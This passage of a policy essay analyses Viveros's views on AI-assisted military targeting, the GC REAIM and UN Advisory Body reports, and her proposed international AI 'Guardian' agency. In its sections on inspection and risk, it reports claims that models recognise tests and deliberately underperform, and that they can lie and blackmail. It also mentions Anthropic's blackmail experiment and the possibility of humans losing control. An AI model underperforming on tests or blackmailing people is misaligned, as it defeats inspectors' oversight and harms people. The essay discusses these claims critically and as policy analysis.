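Restrictions of this kind are clearly better than a general objection to AI in targeting because they separate uses with very different risks. The collaborator-finding software in Viveros's example would probably fail Zhou and Greipl's test, since it uses remote connections to predict who belongs to the enemy. A program that recommends a smaller bomb for a target officers have already identified might pass. But an army under attack will be tempted to drop the restrictions that slow it down.

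It is not entirely clear how far Viveros opposes using AI to choose targets. The introduction to her essay describes her as opposing any reliance on AI systems to identify, select and engage targets. In her conclusion, she makes the milder demand that "effective human judgment" be a hard requirement throughout an operation. She also wants the software reviewed under Article 36 as rigorously as any weapon, which would make little sense if she wanted to ban all of it. But she thinks that preserving human judgment is currently "very difficult, if not unattainable". Together, her requirements would rule out most of these systems for now but could allow them later.

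### Which flaws are permanent

Viveros describes AI systems as "immutably fallible" because of brittleness, hallucinations and misalignment. Later work supports this only in part.

Bruun and Bo think that removing all bias is nearly impossible but that developers and users can reduce the harm it does. This supports Viveros's claim that bias will last, but it does not show that bias will always be bad enough to rule the software out. On hallucination, Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues that generative AI is often only about 50 per cent accurate and that armies should not treat it as a valid tool for targeting. A target list that was half wrong would be indefensible, but accuracy depends on the model and the task, and models have improved greatly since Viveros wrote in 2024. A figure like this is therefore evidence about particular systems, not about all future AI.

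Brittleness is the flaw most likely to be permanent, because the enemy partly causes it. Zhou and Greipl note that war is volatile and that opponents try to deceive each other, which makes it hard to find training data that will still fit the next battle. Better engineering can't remove an opponent's reason to behave unexpectedly. Schwarz cites a suggestion that drone systems need updating every six to twelve weeks to remain effective, and expects AI systems to need updates more often. If an army doesn't update its software, the error rate measured in testing goes out of date as the enemy adapts, but if it does, it has to test the software again during the war.

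GC REAIM found "little empirical evidence" that using AI to identify targets reduces harm to civilians. This counts against the claim that AI will make wars more humane, but it does not show that AI increases the harm, and armies keep most of the relevant data secret. Elsewhere, GC REAIM goes further and refers to repeated failures to comply with humanitarian law. Its sources there are Viveros's own 2021 book and a report by an advocacy group, so the passage is not independent support for her view.

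### Guidelines, binding law or refusal

Viveros was one of that report's 17 commissioners, who worked under a South Korean chair, and she sat on its five-person drafting committee. The commissioners and the chair share responsibility for the text, so it shows what she was willing to accept, which may be less than she would have asked for alone.

GC REAIM's main idea is that developers should build legal and ethical compliance into a system from the start. For military AI in general, including decision support systems, it recommends thorough testing, training for users, records of who decided what, and ways for operators to challenge what the software proposes. It would leave much of this to national policy. Only one of its five core recommendations is for a legally binding commitment, to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. Its more detailed guidance also recommends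 a binding agreement to prevent incidents involving military AI.

According to HCSS, UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu praised the report for its red lines, including one against AI that selects and engages targets autonomously and another against AI in nuclear decisions. On autonomous targeting, the commission quotes the UN Advisory Body. Neither red line would stop an officer from approving a target after twenty seconds, because a human still makes the decision. The report therefore offers only guidance on the systems that Viveros calls the most dangerous. The commission may have accepted this to reach agreement. Horowitz, who sat on the drafting committee with Viveros, said that all states should be able to support the recommendations.

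Schwarz doubts that guidance of this kind can work. AI changes so often that regulators see where the red lines should be only after armies have begun to use a system. Venture capital funds, which have put about $130 billion into military technology start-ups since 2021, also have a stake in rapid adoption because they expect quick contracts and high returns. Schwarz concludes that "responsible AI" in war will remain an illusion unless armies are willing not to use AI when the risks exceed the benefits.

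The point about money is weaker than it looks, because drug companies and aircraft makers also want quick profits and governments regulate them with some success. But their regulators can inspect the product and keep it off the market, whereas an army usually judges its own software in secret. Schwarz's argument is therefore strong against voluntary principles but weaker against rules an outside body could enforce.

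Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, wants binding law instead of guidelines. Its main aim is a treaty on autonomous weapons, which would not automatically cover software that leaves the decision to a human. A law covering these decision support systems would have to regulate how humans approve strikes, perhaps by specifying what an officer must check first. The Geneva talks came close to this with the requirement that humans review targets selected by AI, but the United States and Russia reportedly forced it out of the text.

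### What states have agreed

The main diplomatic meetings on military AI as a whole are the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, or REAIM, from which GC REAIM takes its name. According to GC REAIM, 58 states endorsed a "Call to Action" at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023, and 63 endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul the following year. Neither document is binding. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries present at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, signed the declaration, and that the United States and China did not. This was a poor result for voluntary principles, which are supposed to be easier to agree on than a treaty.

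The UN has a separate process for military uses of AI other than autonomous weapons. In December 2024, the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General for a report on the subject. He recommended a permanent dialogue open to all states, as GC REAIM later did. The Netherlands put forward a follow-up resolution in 2025, and an informal exchange took place in Geneva in June 2026. States could discuss decision support systems there, but the exchange was not a negotiation on binding rules.

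In November 2024, according to GC REAIM, the United States and China reached a narrower agreement of their own, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement does not cover conventional strikes. Extending it to them would change little unless the two countries also specified what human control requires, because an officer who approves a strike after a twenty-second glance at the screen is formally in control of the decision.

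## The UN Advisory Body and the case for an international AI agency

Most of the rules that states have accepted for military AI are voluntary, and no outside body checks whether states follow them. Viveros wants an international AI agency that would check compliance and could act against violators. The Advisory Body considered such an agency while she was a member and decided in September 2024 not to recommend one for the time being. Two months later, she argued for one under her own name.

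### How the Advisory Body worked

The idea of an agency is older than the Advisory Body. At a Security Council meeting in 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a new UN entity for AI, according to Digital Watch's *UNSC meeting*. In remarks quoted in CAIDP's *United Nations and Artificial Intelligence*, he named the UN's atomic energy, civil aviation and climate bodies as possible models, and said he would convene an advisory board as a first step. The board's terms of reference invited it to recommend a possible new agency's functions, form and timeline.

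Guterres chose 39 members from 33 countries out of more than 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations. They included officials, academics, campaigners and company executives, such as Mira Murati, then chief technology officer of OpenAI. All served in a personal capacity.

The members published an interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2023), within two months and a final report with the same title in September 2024. In between, they held 18 "deep dives" on particular subjects with more than 500 experts and received more than 250 written submissions. They also commissioned a survey of 348 AI experts from 68 countries. Three-quarters of the respondents were concerned or very concerned about states using AI in armed conflict.

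The final report recommended seven things:

1. a scientific panel to report each year on what AI can do and what risks it poses
2. a policy dialogue between governments, twice a year
3. an exchange to collect and compare technical standards for AI
4. a network of centres to train people and share computing power
5. a global fund for countries that cannot afford these things themselves
6. a framework for the data used to train AI
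7. a small AI office in the UN Secretariat to support the rest

None of the seven recommendations is about weapons, and the members wanted the AI office to focus on civilian uses. They discussed military AI mainly in a separate box, where they wrote that "kill decisions should not be automated through AI". They backed the call for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026 and wanted a red line against relying on AI to select and engage targets autonomously. They also asked states to make weapons manufacturers review their designs, and to keep control of military AI until it is decommissioned so that criminals and terrorists cannot acquire it.

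The box contains no specific rule for decision support systems, which Viveros considers the most dangerous. "AI-assisted targeting" appears only in a list of risks to individuals elsewhere in the report.

### What can be traced to Viveros

According to ICRAC's biography, Viveros was the Advisory Body's co-lead for peace and security. The body held three deep dives on the subject in April and May 2024, and no more than two on any other. But the final report names only co-chairs and co-rapporteurs, not leads for each subject, and none of the five working groups in the interim report was for peace and security. Viveros may have run the three sessions or drafted the box on military AI, but there is no independent account of what the role involved.

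The clearest clue to her influence is *Global AI Governance* (2024), a United Nations University notice for a talk she gave in Tokyo, published two months before the final report. The notice calls for a central authority and lists its functions, ending with verification and validation, enforcement, accountability, remedies for harm and emergency response. The final report has almost the same list in the same order. Viveros might have supplied the wording or taken it from a draft the members were sharing. The notice describes these functions as necessary now, but the members wrote only that such functions might become necessary for AI.

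The final report represents a "majority consensus", and the Advisory Body's members did not have to endorse every point. Viveros put her name to the report, which shows that she broadly agreed with it, but not that she wrote or supported any particular sentence.

### The case for a "Guardian"

In *Why Should the UN “Govern AI for Humanity”* (2024), Viveros Álvarez begins her own case with AI's dual-use nature. Software that finds earthquake survivors in drone video, for example, could also find soldiers. Many governments want to regulate civilian AI first and leave military AI to each state, a separation Viveros Álvarez calls "illusory".

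Viveros worries especially about criminals and terrorists who adapt civilian systems. This is the strongest part of the dual-use argument, because a treaty on military weapons would not stop a drug cartel from putting a downloaded model on a drone. She proposes import and export controls to keep unsafe models away from such groups, but these would do little about models that anyone can already download.

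Dual-use technology does not always need a single set of rules, though. Chlorine purifies drinking water but has also killed soldiers, so the chemical weapons treaty allows factories to make it and bans its use as a weapon. The OPCW still has to inspect civilian factories to enforce the ban, and an AI agency would similarly need access to civilian companies. That is a good reason to let one agency monitor both civilian and military AI, but not to apply the same rules to both. Including armies might also lead states that guard their military secrets to refuse to join.

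Viveros next argues that voluntary rules lack force because they depend on the goodwill of states and technology companies. In practice, they leave the companies to regulate themselves, despite an obvious conflict of interest. The Advisory Body's final report contains a partial counterexample, the Financial Action Task Force. The G7 countries set it up in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it is not based on a treaty. Its members review one another, and a country that ignores its recommendations damages its own reputation. Voluntary rules can work if breaking them has serious consequences, but AI has no comparable system yet.

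She also objects to the number of separate initiatives. She lists more than twenty, from the European Union's AI Act to the Rome Call for AI Ethics, and argues that their overlaps and contradictions leave gaps for people to exploit. She gives no example of two that contradict each other. The evidence that such initiatives exclude many countries is better. The Advisory Body examined seven prominent initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries had joined all of them, while 118, mostly in the Global South, had joined none.

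She proposes a central authority that she calls a "Guardian". It would harmonise standards, help poorer states apply them, watch for dangerous uses, verify compliance, enforce the rules and coordinate emergency responses. She writes that any form of governance would be moot without "muscle and teeth".

### The agencies it borrows from

Viveros would model the Guardian on several existing bodies. One is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose scientists assess published research for governments. She takes from it a method for agreeing on the facts, but the panel cannot make any government act on them.

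She looks to the International Civil Aviation Organization and the International Maritime Organization as models for common standards. Experts from industry and governments write the aviation standards, auditors check that states apply them, and countries can restrict market access for states that don't. This is why an aircraft from New York can land in Geneva without a new safety audit. Countries could likewise refuse to let a company sell an AI model that had not passed agreed tests. However, the Advisory Body pointed out that civilian aviation and shipping are easy to separate from their military counterparts. If Viveros is right that civilian and military AI cannot be separated, these agencies are poor models for the military half of her proposal.

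The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OPCW most closely resemble the Guardian. The IAEA helps states use nuclear energy peacefully, and in return they accept inspections to show that they are not diverting material to weapons. The Advisory Body counted 182 states with comprehensive agreements of this kind.

Even the IAEA cannot punish a state by itself. It can report a violation to the Security Council, where the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain each have a veto. Viveros considers enforcement the most important part of her proposal, but it is the least developed. She does not explain what her Guardian would do if one of those five states broke the rules.

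### What the Advisory Body decided

In its final report, the Advisory Body wrote of the agency that "we are not recommending this action currently". The members found that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers of verification and enforcement, and that states had little interest in an expensive new organisation. They instead proposed what the UN could realistically achieve within a year.

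Their closing pages nevertheless describe a possible agency much like the Guardian. It could monitor systems that threaten international peace, investigate incidents, verify that states meet their obligations and coordinate emergency responses. The members suggested that states might consider it if developers seemed likely to build AI that nobody could control or contain, if systems appeared that nobody could trace to a person, company or state, or if there were signs of "superintelligence". Their warning that a response might come too late if states wait for a threat to emerge is a good argument against their own decision to wait.

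Viveros and the Advisory Body therefore disagree more about timing than design. In its interim report, the Body estimated that a scientific assessment would take 6 to 12 months to set up, and that verification and enforcement would each take more than 36 months. On that schedule, a Guardian would not have existed before the end of 2026 even if work had begun immediately.

On the day the final report came out, Viveros acknowledged that it did not yet recommend an agency with enforcement powers. She told Silicon Republic (*UN AI body*) that plans for one "should continue to be discussed". Her November essay is much firmer. It cites both reports for the functions an agency could perform, but does not mention that the advisory body's members had declined to recommend one.

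### States that refuse and software that is hard to inspect

The United States has ruled out anything like the Guardian. At a Security Council debate in September 2025, its representative rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control" over AI, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. The representative argued that broad overregulation stifles innovation and concentrates power, making it easier to use AI for tyranny. The concern about concentrated power has some merit, since an agency that could inspect every leading laboratory would hold valuable secrets and great power. Viveros asks for accountability from everyone who builds or uses AI but does not say who would oversee the Guardian.

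Other governments were more receptive. Panama called for an international regulatory framework, and Sierra Leone called for global governance to limit the power of a few countries and companies. China's representative urged states to reach a consensus on global governance, which falls well short of agreeing to inspections.

An agency could start without the United States. If enough countries required its approval before a model could be sold, American companies would have a reason to meet its standards, much as airlines meet aviation standards. But the agency could not inspect American laboratories without permission, and its control over market access would give it no leverage over the American armed forces.

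Inspection would be difficult even if every state agreed to it. An IAEA inspector can detect missing uranium by measuring a store, sealing it and measuring it again on the next visit. This method would not detect the copying of an AI model, because the original stays in place, and the copy may fit on a few disks. The Advisory Body noted that nuclear weapons are expensive to build and difficult to hide, and expected weaponised AI to be cheap to build and easy to hide.

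Inspectors might have more success with computing hardware. Training the most powerful models takes large data centres full of specialised chips, which use a lot of electricity. Inspectors could count the chips and check what they had been used for. This could reveal a large training run, but not how someone later used the finished model, which needs far less hardware to run.

Inspectors could also test the models, but at the Carnegie Council panel in November 2025, Trisha Ray of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, said that models can recognise a test and deliberately underperform. Nuclear inspectors do not have this problem with uranium. An agency could still investigate incidents and compare companies' records, but these problems make the IAEA a much weaker precedent than Viveros suggests.

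### What became of the recommendations

In a June 2025 interview in Carnegie Council's *Empowerment, Ownership, & Agency* (2025), Viveros said that the seven recommendations "were adopted at the Summit of the Future", a UN meeting held in September 2024. Her statement is wrong if "adopted" means that states agreed to carry out all seven. In the same answer, she said the scientific panel and the policy dialogue were still under discussion.

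The summit produced the Global Digital Compact, in which states committed to the dialogue, according to the United Nations (2026). The General Assembly did not create the dialogue and the panel until 26 August 2025, according to UNRIC's *The artificial intelligence we want*. Viveros also considers the AI office to have been in place since January 2025 under Amandeep Singh Gill, another member of the Advisory Body.

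The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity, as the Advisory Body's members did. Guterres told them in March 2026 that they were in "a race against time", according to Global Issues' *‘The world is looking to you for clarity’, UN chief tells AI experts* (2026). They published a preliminary report just before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance that July, warning that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities, according to IISD. At the launch, Guterres told governments "do not wait", UN News (2026) reported.

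The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants. Recurring themes included unequal access to AI, human rights, the protection of children and international cooperation, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The next session is due in New York in May 2027, according to Fudan University (2026), so the Dialogue is meeting less often than the Advisory Body wanted.

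Progress on the other recommendations has been slower. In July 2026, Guterres was still promising proposals to help countries build AI capacity, according to a UN transcript, which suggests that the training network and the fund were unfinished. The standards exchange and the data framework have received much less attention.

Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can inspect a laboratory or penalise a state. In November 2025, Viveros said she hoped they would lead to some kind of binding treaty. The UN has also kept military AI separate. None of the Dialogue's four themes is military, and Klare (2026) reported in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that states discussed military AI at an exchange held under its own resolution.

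### Which risks come first

Viveros thinks governments should deal with present harms before they worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. In the June 2025 interview, she said 2.6 billion people have no steady internet connection and 750 million have no electricity. She argued that AGI is "completely outside" these people's interests, needs and priorities.

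Viveros told Ula Rutkowska of Apolitical, a network for public servants, that the Global South mostly consumes AI instead of producing it, which leaves it more exposed to the risks. Its languages and cultures are poorly represented in training data. It also lacks computing power. The Advisory Body found that none of the world's top 100 computing clusters capable of training large models was in a developing country. Viveros has set up a free platform where start-ups, students and researchers in the Global South can share solutions without depending on governments.

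Her figures show that billions of people have little power over AI, but they don't show that AGI matters less to those people. A farmer without electricity could still die in a pandemic engineered with the help of AI. People who have no say in how companies build powerful systems arguably have more reason to want early limits on those systems.

Viveros also distrusts the motives behind the warnings. She said in June 2025 that people were promising "apocalypse and destruction" to fuel an arms race and attract resources. Some companies may well do this, but that does not explain everyone's concern. In September 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio warned the Security Council about the loss of human control and called for more research on safe AI and substantial government oversight.

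Viveros also warned in her November 2024 essay that the growing autonomy of unregulated AI raised the possibility of "overall control escaping from humans", with catastrophic and existential risks. A year later, arguing against fatalism at the Carnegie Council panel, she said that AI was "just a tool" and that "we are still in charge", but added that many things could go wrong. The two statements are compatible if she meant that people can still choose to impose limits, but the second is far more reassuring.

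Two other speakers at the Carnegie Council panel gave reasons to take the earlier warning seriously. Ray said that language models can already lie and blackmail people, and that such problems will be worse with AGI. Michael Breen of the AI company Anthropic replied that the company had run an experiment to test whether blackmail would happen and then disclosed the results.

The experiment suggests that a model can behave in ways its makers do not want, so "just a tool" describes the risk poorly, although a deliberate experiment is far from the loss of overall control that Viveros feared in 2024. The phrase works better as a statement about responsibility, since people build these models and decide where to use them. Breen thought that AI could either greatly increase people's power to act for themselves or "seduce us into surrendering that agency completely", depending on how people design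 and use it. On that view, people could be in charge now and still gradually give up control.

This makes it hard to treat loss of control as a distant problem that competes with present ones. Viveros partly acknowledged this at the same panel, when she listed misalignment among the "day-to-day risks" that people cannot ignore.
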